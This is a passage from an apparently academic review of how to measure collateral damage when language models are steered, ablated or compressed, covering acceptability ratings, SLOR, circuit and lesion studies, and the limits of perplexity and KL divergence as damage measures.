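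Raters can answer the second question, but the order of the questions matters. Leivada and Westergaard warn that giving raters a meaning in advance can influence their ratings. They compare this to an experiment in which people gave higher estimates of Gandhi's age at death after being asked whether he was older or younger than 144. A safer procedure for steered text is to collect the naturalness rating first, then ask raters what the text claims and compare their answers with what it should have said. This comparison shows whether the text conveys the right content, but checking whether that content is true requires a separate comparison with the facts.

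### Degrees of acceptability

Many sentences are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. When Sprouse and colleagues ranked several hundred sentence types by average rating, the averages rose steadily, with no gap between acceptable and unacceptable types. Linguists call this gradience. Lau and colleagues also found it in individual people's ratings, so it doesn't arise only from averaging yes and no answers.

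Acceptability ratings may come in degrees because grammar itself does, or because memory, plausibility and other influences spread the ratings out even though the rules are strict. *Continuous Acceptability, Categorical Grammaticality, and Experimental Syntax* (Sprouse, 2007) defends strict rules with two kinds of experiment. In the first, Sprouse repeated each of four ungrammatical constructions 10 or 14 times. Repetition can make grammatical constructions sound better, but it had no significant effect on these. With only 17 to 24 people per experiment, he could have missed a small effect.

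The second used magnitude estimation with an ungrammatical reference sentence, "What do you think Larry bought a shirt and?" Two constructions that had scored above this type of sentence in an earlier experiment no longer did. Only the grammatical fillers scored higher than the reference. Raters seem to have treated the reference as an upper limit for bad sentences, which suggests that they divide sentences into good and bad even when the task doesn't ask them to.

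Both explanations predict gradient ratings, so a fluency study doesn't have to choose between them. But it must treat its cutoff as a choice, because the ratings have no natural boundary at 0.95 or any other value. If the study uses a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels, the score reflects the classifier's confidence that a sentence is acceptable, which may differ from how acceptable people find it.

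Context also shifts the ratings. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments in which people rated sentences after reading a passage. Even when the passage was irrelevant, they rated bad sentences higher and good sentences lower than in isolation, probably because reading the passage left less attention for the sentence. A relevant passage also helps people make sense of a faulty sentence, and it raised the low ratings further. Raters may therefore report a smaller difference between steered and unsteered answers when the answers appear below a long prompt than when they appear alone.

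### Predicting ratings from probability

Collecting ratings is slow, so Lau and colleagues asked whether a language model's probabilities could predict them. A sentence's raw probability is not an adequate measure of acceptability. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word. Longer sentences also tend to be less probable, even when they sound natural. One sentence in their study received an average rating of 3.69 out of 4, although it occurs only once in a collection of almost 5 million sentences.

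A cutoff on raw probability also fails because only a finite number of sentences can pass it, while a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences. The probabilities of all sentences must add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of at least 0.01. A lower cutoff allows more sentences, but still a finite number.

Lau and colleagues therefore correct the probability for length and word frequency. Their most reliable formula is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which other researchers had introduced for a different task:

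SLOR(s) = (log P_m(s) − log P_u(s)) / |s|

P_m(s) is the probability the model assigns to the sentence s. P_u(s) is the probability s would have if each word appeared independently at its usual frequency, and |s| is the number of words. SLOR thus measures how much more probable the words are in this order than they would be based on their frequencies alone, averaged over the length of the sentence.

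Suppose a model gives "I saw a cat" a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the word frequencies multiply to 10⁻¹². With logarithms to base 10, SLOR is (−8 + 12) / 4 = 1. If "yak" is a thousand times rarer than "cat" and the model's probability for the sentence falls by the same factor, "I saw a yak" also scores (−11 + 15) / 4 = 1. Scrambling the first sentence to "cat a saw I" leaves the word frequencies unchanged, so if the model's probability falls to 10⁻¹³, the score drops to (−13 + 12) / 4 = −0.25.

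Lau and colleagues created test sentences of varying quality by machine-translating ordinary sentences into another language and back, which introduced errors. Lappin and Lau report in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars* that SLOR scores from a small neural network correlated with people's ratings at 0.57 in English and 0.69 in German. The English correlation accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings.

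Chomsky had dismissed this approach long before, calling the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion (quoted in Manning 2003, *Probabilistic Syntax*). One of his arguments was that a simple model based on word pairs gives zero probability to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and to the same words in reverse, because their word pairs never appeared in its training data. But this is a limitation of the simple model. Lappin and Lau cite work from 2000 in which a better model, trained on newspaper text, gave the original a much higher probability than the reversed version.

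Sprouse and colleagues object that SLOR does worse on the sentences linguists care about. It accounted for only 10% to 31% of the variation in ratings on examples from a journal and a textbook and on the 120 word orders of Chomsky's sentence. Linguists' good-or-bad labels accounted for 61% on the journal examples and 75% on the textbook ones. Lappin and Lau call this comparison circular because the labels are human judgments, not the output of a working grammar. That is a fair defence of their theory of grammar, but the low figures are still a problem for anyone who wants to use SLOR as a measuring instrument.

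The formula also doesn't suit every model. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR performed poorly with the models tested there. Lappin says that for BERT and a similar model, a formula that corrects only for length worked best, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.74. Newer models did better in a 2026 study that he describes. Corrected probabilities from open models had rank correlations with human ratings of up to 0.79, and the correlation reached 0.89 for ratings that GPT-4o gave when asked directly. The rated sentences contained translation errors, so the results don't show whether the newer models would also do better on the linguists' examples.

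Another objection is that probability mixes knowledge of language with knowledge of the world. Manning gives the example that "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio", for reasons unrelated to grammar. SLOR removes much of that difference by correcting for word frequency, but it doesn't remove the extra probability a model gives "Paris" over "Lyon" as the subject of "is the capital of France". A false sentence may therefore get a somewhat lower SLOR score than a true one, but a surprising truth would also score lower, and a popular misconception could score well.

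### What a fall or a steady score is worth

Acceptability ratings depend on a sentence's grammatical form, how easy it is to process and, to some extent, whether its meaning is plausible. A fluency score that predicted these ratings perfectly would still miss false statements, such as the earlier example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and invalid inferences, such as "All whales are mammals and some mammals live on land, so some whales live on land". Every clause in that inference is well formed, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A rater who knows about whales might find the ending odd, but wouldn't have that clue if the same faulty argument were about an unfamiliar company's accounts.

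A drop in the score is more informative than a steady score. An unsteered model normally writes well-formed text, so if its score drops under steering, something has probably gone wrong with its writing. But there is no particular reason to expect a loss of knowledge or reasoning to change the form of its sentences.

Suppose a researcher tests 200 steering settings, of which 100 damage the model's arithmetic and 100 do not, and the fluency score falls for 30 of the damaging settings and 5 of the harmless ones. Of the 35 settings with a lower score, 30 are damaging, or 86%. Of the 165 with a steady score, 70 are damaging, or 42%. A lower score therefore raises the estimated chance of damage from 50% to 86%, while a steady score reduces it only to 42%. The same pattern appears whenever most damaging settings leave the fluency score steady and few harmless ones lower it.

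A model's acceptability score can fall because the steering worked. Steering towards legal prose might produce long nested sentences that are correct but hard to read, and steering towards a regional dialect might produce sentences that a classifier trained on Standard English marks as errors. Reading a sample of the low-scoring answers should show whether the text is broken or merely unusual.

When a model's acceptability score stays steady after steering or ablation, reading its fluent answers isn't enough to check that its other abilities are intact, because readers won't notice mistakes they don't know enough to recognize. To claim that steering left the model's arithmetic intact, a researcher has to test it on arithmetic problems.

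## Why a damaged model can keep its grammar

A steered model might get worse at arithmetic but keep its grammar for either of two reasons. The model might use separate components for grammar and arithmetic, so an intervention can damage one set and miss the other. Or the intervention might damage every ability, and arithmetic might be easier to disrupt than grammar. Researchers have looked for separate components by tracing which ones a model uses for each task, and by removing components to see which abilities it loses.

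### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of linguistic ability. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right. It includes knowing that "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, world knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation as it changes.

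Formal competence covers only part of meaning, namely knowing what words mean and combining them into the meaning of a sentence. General knowledge about the things described counts as functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Language models recognized the form of such sentences but had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, the semantics is too.

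The distinction comes from research on the human brain. Brain scans show a network of regions that responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Some neuroscientists dispute parts of this account, and a transformer need not be organized like a brain.

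Mahowald and colleagues also describe the common fallacy of assuming that anyone or anything good at language must be good at thinking. A researcher who checks a steered model only for fluency makes much the same assumption. Mahowald and colleagues judged the functional abilities of language models in 2023 and early 2024 to be patchy, and models have improved a great deal since. The distinction between language and thinking is still useful for deciding what to test.

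### Do grammar and reasoning use different circuits?

Hanna and colleagues looked for the distinction between formal and functional tasks inside five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks included making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The five functional tasks included naming a country's capital, remembering which box holds an object, and giving a plausible end date for a war that began in 1842.

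For each task they searched for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections between components that is enough to do the task. They paired each prompt with a corrupted version that called for a different answer, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They estimated how much the answer would change if a given connection carried the values from the corrupted prompt, and ranked the connections by the size of that effect. The circuit was the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried corrupted values. They measured this as faithfulness:

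F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the whole model's score, m_∅ is its score when everything is corrupted, and m_C is its score when only the circuit is intact. If m = 0.9, m_∅ = −0.9 and m_C = 0.63, then F = 1.53 / 1.8 = 0.85.

Hanna and colleagues then compared circuits by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The median overlap between a formal and a functional circuit was also 0.11. Simple arithmetic, which they tested only in Llama 3 8B, overlapped about as little with the formal tasks.

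These figures suggest that grammar and reasoning are separate, but the median overlap between two different formal tasks was only 0.15. Verb agreement overlaps with the other grammar tasks hardly more than a typical formal task overlaps with a functional one. The models seem to have many small grammar circuits rather than one, so an intervention could spare verb agreement and still damage another part of grammar. The circuits do share a common core, since each included all of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs).

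Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division between formal and functional tasks when they ran one task's circuit on another task. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions across the groups. They argue that this test measures similarity fairly because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. The pattern was stronger when they repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons. But a typical formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, so this is modest evidence for a shared grammar mechanism.

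If the circuits are this separate, ablating a few attention heads could remove one ability and leave grammar almost intact. Ablating an MLP is more likely to affect both. Steering also seems hard to confine to one circuit, because the added vector enters the input of every later component.

### Removing parts and reading the output

Neurologists have long inferred a brain region's function from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged. Lesion studies of language models use the same method, disabling part of the network and recording the faults in its output.

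When a lesion harms a model's reasoning but spares its grammar, the two may rely on separate mechanisms, or reasoning may just be more fragile. A second lesion that harms grammar but spares reasoning would complete a double dissociation, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms because a difference in fragility can't explain it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5 32B had to explain how aging in heat affects a rubber band. Ablating neurons linked to physical reasoning left the answer grammatical but made its conclusions wrong. When neurons linked to language were ablated instead, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. We would expect this pattern from separate mechanisms, though a single question can't show how general it is.

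In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models of about 1 billion parameters and zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix at a time. The damaged models answered prompts from a test based on the assessment of people with aphasia, and a Gemini model marked each answer for 21 possible symptoms. Replacing the weights with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

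Roll and colleagues found that damage to the MLPs shifted a model's answers towards unclear meaning, stock phrases and departures from the topic, while damage to attention harmed fluency more. The shifts were small, the largest being a rise of 2.2 percentage points in unclear meaning. But the difference remained when they compared attention and MLP damage that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity alone does not explain it.

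Some of the off-topic answers were fluent. One damaged model, asked to describe a scene, wrote several correct sentences about a girl in a park, added that this was a good description, and then refused the request. The symptom list doesn't include factual or arithmetic errors, so the study can't show whether reasoning failed in answers that read well. This gap matters more for larger models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ablations confined to one layer produced no detectable symptoms, but the model may still have lost knowledge or arithmetic ability.

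*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to produce particular kinds of aphasia in language models. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense, while people with Broca's aphasia speak in halting fragments. The study trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who retold *Cinderella* or explained how to make a sandwich. It then ablated attention heads in 11 models, adding heads until the classifier gave the model's answer a probability above 0.5 of belonging to the target type, and restoring any that weren't needed. It found a set of heads that met this threshold for Wernicke's aphasia in 17 of 22 combinations of model and task, and for Broca's in 15.

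The two kinds of lesion overlapped. Typically, 54% of the heads in the smaller set were also in the larger one, and if removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too. The type of fault also depended on the prompt used in the search, and only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts showed the intended type. The damage was still broad. The lesioned models typically got 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition items right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. On two MMLU subjects, the probability of the correct answer typically fell to about 41% of its original value. An evaluator who read only the fluent *Cinderella* story would have missed most of this.

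The same study also steered intact models, using the difference between their average activations on the patients' transcripts and on those of healthy speakers. With steering, the aphasia type did carry over to new prompts. At least one of two experts labeled 44 of 77 Wernicke-steered answers as Wernicke-like. Steering can therefore produce fluent text that makes little sense. But the steering was meant to do this, so the result doesn't show how often steering for other purposes has the same effect.

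### A selective loss that may not be selective

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. They gave 20 models two kinds of story. In one, a person might have a false belief, such as where his keys are after someone has moved them. In the other, an object such as an outdated bus timetable might contain false information. They then zeroed the units (single numbers in the activations) that differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units that differed least.

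Zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind questions and on questions about implied meaning, such as irony. It did not credibly lower accuracy on two ordinary language benchmarks, BLiMP and SNLI. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, and SNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. None of these tests required the models to write anything.

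This may be a loss of social reasoning with grammar intact, but the evidence is uncertain. On the statistical model's scale, performance fell by 0.30 on implied meaning and by 0.13 on the language benchmarks. The 95% interval for the benchmark fall ran from −0.10 to 0.35, so performance on the benchmarks may also have declined. The difference between the two falls was too uncertain to count as credible.

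Zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on implied meaning by only 0.07 more than zeroing the control units did, which suggests that about three-quarters of the loss came from zeroing that many units, whichever ones they were. Zeroing the theory-of-mind units also harmed object tracking about as much as it harmed social reasoning, so the units may not be specific to reasoning about minds.

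### The out-of-region account

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation of steering damage that doesn't need separate mechanisms. In their account, described earlier, strong steering pushes activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. They represent how well those layers can still use an activation by a number D, which is close to 1 inside the region and falls towards 0 outside it:

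D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m is the steering strength and m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation lies in the region. L and p control how quickly D falls, and all three can differ between positive and negative steering. Utility, their measure of whether the model gives a coherent and relevant answer, then follows

log-odds of utility = βD(m) + b

where β and b are constants. For the target behavior, they replace β with a term that grows with m. The behavior therefore strengthens at first and fades once D falls fast enough, which matches the rise and fall of persona traits in *What Can We Actually Steer?*

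Losses can look selective even if the same decay applies to every ability. For example, a model answering two-choice questions might have log-odds of a correct answer of 6 for grammar and 1 for arithmetic. If b and m₀ are 0, p is 1 and L is 4, then D is 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4.

| Steering strength | D | Grammar accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 73.1% |
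| 2 | 0.5 | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 76.9% | 55.0% |

At strength 2, arithmetic has lost 11 points and grammar fewer than 5, although the log-odds have halved on both. The log-odds on grammar started so high that halving them changed few answers. Long written solutions would probably lose even more points, since errors accumulate.

The fitted utility curves usually have an R² above 0.97. But each curve has eight adjustable constants, so a close fit to a smooth rise and fall is weak evidence for the explanation behind the curve. Utility is also a single score, so we can't tell from Xu and colleagues' results whether grammar and reasoning decline together.

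More direct support comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curve fitted to the model's ordinary activations kept the outputs close to those the model produces naturally, while steering in a straight line took them far away. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites a finding that steering moves activations to points that almost certainly no prompt produces. That alone needn't cause harm, since even a tiny step could lead to such a point. In Xu and colleagues' account, harm depends on the distance from the region.

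### How far the evidence decides

If grammar and reasoning have separate mechanisms, damage should depend mainly on where an intervention acts. An intervention should harm one ability if it reaches only the components that ability depends on, and many abilities if it reaches shared components such as the MLPs. If the out-of-region account is correct, damage should depend mainly on how far the intervention moves the activations. A small step should do little harm, a moderate one should harm the fragile abilities first, and a large one should harm everything, including grammar.

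The effect of ablation depends on its location. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compared lesions that each removed 2% of the model's units. In its example, random lesions left the answer to "How are you today?" largely coherent, while targeted ones reduced it to repetition or off-topic fragments. The rubber-band example and the different effects of attention and MLP damage also suggest that location matters. But the targeted lesions damaged the writing itself, so they aren't evidence that reasoning can fail while the writing stays fluent.

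The size of the change seems to matter more for steering. Raj found that the loss in predicting Wikipedia text rose with relative steering strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This correlation fits the out-of-region account but doesn't rule out selective damage on top of a general decline. Both probably occur, but no study described here separates them for steering.

To test whether the same underlying damage affects every ability, one could steer a model in two unrelated directions, each at the strength that lowers its arithmetic score by 5 points, and compare the losses in factual recall. If it does, the two losses should be about equal, and a fragile test such as arithmetic could give early warning of damage elsewhere. If factual recall instead drops 1 point with one direction and 10 with the other, arithmetic is a poor guide to other abilities, and each ability needs its own test.

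## Measuring cost by perplexity and by divergence from the original model

Testing every ability separately is slow, so researchers often start with a general measure of damage. They check how well the altered model still predicts ordinary text, or how far its predictions have moved from those of the original model. Both measures are computed directly from the models' probabilities, so neither needs an answer key or a judge.

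### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

As a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its average negative log-likelihood on a text of N tokens, which researchers usually call the loss, is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually appears at position t. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = exp(L)

If a model gives each token in the text a probability of 0.25, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. A model that predicts the text better has a lower perplexity. A rise of 0.01 in the loss raises perplexity by about 1%.

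KL divergence compares two models' full predictions at the same position. With p for the unsteered model and q for the altered one, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

where the sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers usually report the average over many positions.

Suppose the unsteered model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the text continues with the first token, both models have the same loss at that position, but the KL divergence between them is 0.42 because the other two tokens have swapped probabilities.

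In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call perplexity a capability metric, which can get better or worse, and KL divergence a distance metric. A distance metric shows only that the model has changed, and the change might be an improvement.

### Two measurements called perplexity

Steering studies use "perplexity" for two different measurements. Some measure how well the altered model predicts a fixed text written by people. Others have the altered model write the text and use the unsteered model or a separate one to score it, which measures how predictable the altered model's writing is.

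*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports perplexity on human text from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The directions used to steer the model against deception came from either the last token of the prompt or the tokens of the response. For one kind of fabrication, the prompt-based direction gave a perplexity of 5.23 at strength −0.5, 7.28 at −1 and 13.85 at −1.5, while the response-based direction gave 7.99, 48.17 and 276 at the same strengths. Random vectors left perplexity close to its unsteered value. The response-based directions also steered less effectively.

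*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steers a model towards several values at once and measures the perplexity of its answers to 50 questions, using Llama 3.2 3B with the steering switched off. Mean perplexity was 2.27 for unsteered answers and 2.48 or 2.60 for steered ones, depending on the method. The paper concludes that steering does limited harm. But the scoring model was given each answer without its question, so a fluent answer to some other question could have scored just as well.

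### Why dull writing scores well

Perplexity of the output can improve as the writing gets worse. Suppose the altered model q samples a text and the unsteered model p scores it. The expected loss per token is

H(q) + KL(q‖p)

where H(q) is the entropy of the altered model's predictions, a measure of how varied its choices are. If steering lowers H(q) from 2.0 to 1.2 and raises KL(q‖p) from 0 to 0.5, the expected loss falls from 2.0 to 1.7 and perplexity falls from 7.4 to 5.5. The altered model has moved away from the original, but its output scores better because it is less varied.

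Repetition makes this worse because the scoring model's predictions depend on the earlier text, so after several copies of a sentence it assigns a high probability to another copy. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports that repeated passages lowered perplexity although they often added nothing to text quality. It also reports that short texts tended to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation could change the score a great deal. Steering can easily change the length and punctuation of answers.

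*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in 48 combinations of model and method. The output's perplexity, measured with a separate model, had a rank correlation of zero with a judge model's fluency ratings. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is easy to predict, so it had low perplexity. Fine-tuned models sometimes wrote fluent and original descriptions with higher perplexity.

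A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, did better, with a correlation of 0.81 to fluency. It is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has six different words out of ten, for a ratio of 0.6, and ten copies of it have a ratio of 0.06. The ratio can't detect a wrong sum, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough for steering methods that do subtler damage than this.

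Text can be too predictable without repeating itself. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), several models rewrote machine-generated text to make it sound human. GPT-2 gave human text a perplexity of 23.69 and Mistral 7B's rewritten text only 9.03, so if lower perplexity counts as better, the rewritten text scored much better than the human text.

Repetition doesn't always lower perplexity. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, repetition and perplexity both rose as steering acted on a larger share of token positions in Gemma 2 2B. Perhaps the steered text contained unlikely words as well as repeated ones. High perplexity is therefore still a reason to look at the output, but low or steady perplexity is hard to interpret.

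*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems in 12 languages and had the unsteered model score the answers, this time with the question included. The perplexity of the steered answers was on average only 1.009 times that of the unsteered ones, while accuracy rose by 4.86 points. The paper takes the steady perplexity as a sign that steering changed which answers the model reached without making its output unnatural, which seems right. But perplexity could also stay steady if steering lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

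Researchers can remove the entropy term by scoring the same output with both models and subtracting the altered model's loss from the unsteered model's. The difference estimates KL(q‖p), but only if the altered model sampled the output from its full distribution. Text produced by always choosing the most likely token is not a sample from q. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) instead uses the steered model to score the unsteered model's answers. If the unsteered model sampled those answers from its full distribution, the rise in loss estimates KL(p‖q). In Llama 3 8B, even steering at strength 1 worsened perplexity on almost all topics.

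### How an average hides damage

A model can't lower its perplexity on human text by writing dull prose, because the text is fixed. But perplexity is an average, so a large loss on a few tokens may barely change it.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. Steering lowers the probability of 10 of them from 0.9 to 0.3 and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss on each of those 10 tokens rises by log(0.9 / 0.3) = 1.10. The average loss therefore rises by 10 × 1.10 / 1,000 = 0.011, which raises perplexity by about 1%.

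Those 10 tokens may decide the answer. If a maths problem depends on three of them, the chance of sampling all three correctly falls from 0.9³ = 73% to 0.3³ = 3%. The same 1% rise in perplexity could also come from a slight decline at all 1,000 tokens, with each probability falling from 0.9 to 0.89. The chance of sampling all three correctly would then be 70%.

Gains on some tokens can also cancel losses on others. If one token's probability halves and another's doubles, perplexity doesn't change. Dutta and colleagues saw something like this in compressed models, whose log-probabilities looked like the original model's with symmetric noise added. They point out that more of this noise would leave perplexity the same but make the generated text worse.

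KL divergence avoids the cancellation because it is never negative at any position, but its average can still hide concentrated damage. If only two tokens are possible at each of the 10 damaged positions, the KL divergence is 0.79 at each of them but averages only 0.008 over the whole text.

### Perplexity and arithmetic at the same settings

Raj also measured perplexity in the 56 steering conditions described earlier, all at strengths chosen to preserve scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The test used 128 passages from WikiText-2, with 256 scored tokens in each. Perplexity rose by 6.63% on average, compared with the 10.24-point fall in GSM8K accuracy.

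A 6.63% rise in perplexity means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 6%. A researcher could plausibly set a limit of 10% on the rise, and the average condition would then have passed despite its loss in arithmetic.

The arithmetic result is less certain for individual conditions, since the fall could be distinguished from chance in only 14 of them. The average is also less certain than it would be with 56 separate samples, because all the conditions used the same 64 questions. The average still shows that arithmetic can get worse even when perplexity rises only modestly.

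Perplexity followed steering strength closely, with an overall rank correlation of 0.82. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Llama 2 7B to 0.91 in Llama 3.1 8B. The loss in GSM8K accuracy had a lower overall correlation with strength, 0.57, but this doesn't necessarily mean that arithmetic depends less on strength. With 64 questions, chance can easily change the order of the conditions, which lowers a rank correlation.

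Perplexity and arithmetic performance both tend to get worse as interventions get stronger, so perplexity gives some warning of damage to arithmetic. It may not identify which of two equally strong interventions did more harm, because the correlations with strength don't show whether perplexity tracks arithmetic performance among conditions of similar strength.

Raj compares perplexity only between versions of the same model, because different models split text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a passage, but one splits it into 400 tokens and the other into 500, their perplexities are 12.2 and 7.4, although they predict the passage equally well. Comparing a steered model with the same model unsteered avoids this problem.

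### Choosing the text

WikiText-2 is convenient because many studies use it, but few people ask a chat model to continue an encyclopedia article. High-quality conversations, such as those in the OpenAssistant Conversations dataset, are closer to the text a steered assistant has to produce. Small versions of popular benchmarks are a useful addition because they test whether the model answers correctly.

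Some change in perplexity may be intended. Steering a model away from toxic language, for example, should raise its perplexity on toxic text. To measure the loss of capability, researchers need text that contains little of the target behaviour. If they also test on text that shows the behaviour, they should report those results separately.

The text must also contain enough tokens that depend on the ability being tested. An article about a river has few that depend on arithmetic, so damage to arithmetic will hardly affect its perplexity. Researchers could instead use correct worked solutions and score only the tokens that state a result. If the probabilities of 10 out of 20 such tokens fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and the others stay the same, perplexity on those 20 tokens rises by 73% instead of 1%.

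Even perplexity on worked solutions may understate the loss in accuracy, because every earlier step the model reads is correct. When the model solves a problem itself, its own mistakes can lead to further errors.

Researchers can compute KL divergence without correct answers, so they can measure it on any prompts that the intervention wasn't meant to affect. A large divergence on prompts about the target behaviour may only show that the steering worked. On unrelated prompts it is a side effect, though possibly a harmless one, such as a preference for a different synonym.

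Raj used this measurement in a control experiment. For each target behaviour, he took eight prompts from each of the other six behaviours, 48 in all, and measured KL divergence at the point where the model had to choose its answer. This check on side effects takes little compute, but it covers only one token per prompt, so it can't detect changes halfway through a long calculation.

For longer answers, *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure divergence on the response alone. The original model generates an answer, and both models then process the prompt and that answer. The average includes only the positions that predict a token of the answer. If a prompt has 300 tokens and the answer has 100, an average over all positions would give three-quarters of the weight to the prompt, which the model never has to generate.

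### Hidden changes in compressed models

Researchers who compress language models have a similar problem. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of the weights. Both are meant to reduce the resources needed to run the model without changing its behaviour. Nikolić and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jaiswal and others in which compressed models kept their perplexity but lost abilities on practical tasks.

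Accuracy can hide changes too. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy generally stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, which they call flips.

Answers change from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. On MMLU, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the answers that had been right and 13.2% of those that had been wrong. Some wrong answers changed to other wrong answers, and the numbers of flips in the two directions were roughly equal.

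The flips seem to matter in longer answers. The same 4-bit model matched the original's accuracy on MMLU to within 1%, but GPT-4 rated its answers in a set of two-part conversations 7.02 out of 10, compared with 7.43 for the original. In one case it failed to begin a story with a given sentence as instructed. GPT-4's ratings are noisy, and some smaller models scored slightly higher after compression, so the ratings alone are moderate evidence. Dutta and colleagues also read the answers and found more mistakes and rambling in those from the compressed models.

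On MMLU, KL divergence rose and fell almost exactly with the number of flips (rank correlation 0.98). Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a distance metric as well as accuracy. In follow-up work, Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL divergence and perplexity summarize the quality of a quantized model better than its size does. They cite 2025 comparisons by Lee and others and by Kurtic and others as evidence that size alone is not enough.

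They compared 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 35B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model, with the originals. Across all versions, those with higher KL divergence tended to have lower benchmark scores (the rank correlation was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among versions close to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Perplexity and the 99th percentile of KL divergence gave much the same results, although the 99th percentile might be expected to better detect damage concentrated in a few tokens.

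The weak correlation among close versions is partly a product of the method. Nikolić and colleagues set the cutoff for "close" at a point below which the correlation was not significant. They also tried keeping only versions with at least 99% of the original's score, which gave correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But those versions had nearly equal scores, which left little difference for any measure to detect, and the groups contained only 16 to 22 versions. The results support using KL divergence to find badly damaged models, but they don't prove that it is useless for lightly damaged ones.

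A formula in the same paper explains why distance and accuracy can come apart:

altered score = original score + V(2f − 1) / N

Here N is the number of questions, V is the number of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, and f is the share of those V questions that the altered model gets right. In the earlier case, a model went from 150 correct answers out of 200 to 138 because 30 answers became wrong and 18 became right. V is therefore 48 and f is 0.375, so the score changes by 48 × (−0.25) / 200, or −6 percentage points. If 24 answers had become wrong and 24 right, V would still be 48, but the score would not have changed.

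Among the Qwen versions close to the original, KL divergence correlated with V at 0.94 but had no clear relationship with f. For Devstral, the correlation with V was 0.55. A larger divergence therefore suggests that more answers have changed, but researchers must grade the answers to learn whether the model got worse.

### What KL divergence means on different texts

The same average KL divergence can also correspond to different numbers of changed tokens. The average over 100 positions is 0.01 if each position has a divergence of 0.01, or if one has a divergence of 1 and the other 99 have none. In the first case, the most likely token could change at several positions where the top two tokens had similar probabilities, while in the second it can change at only one position.

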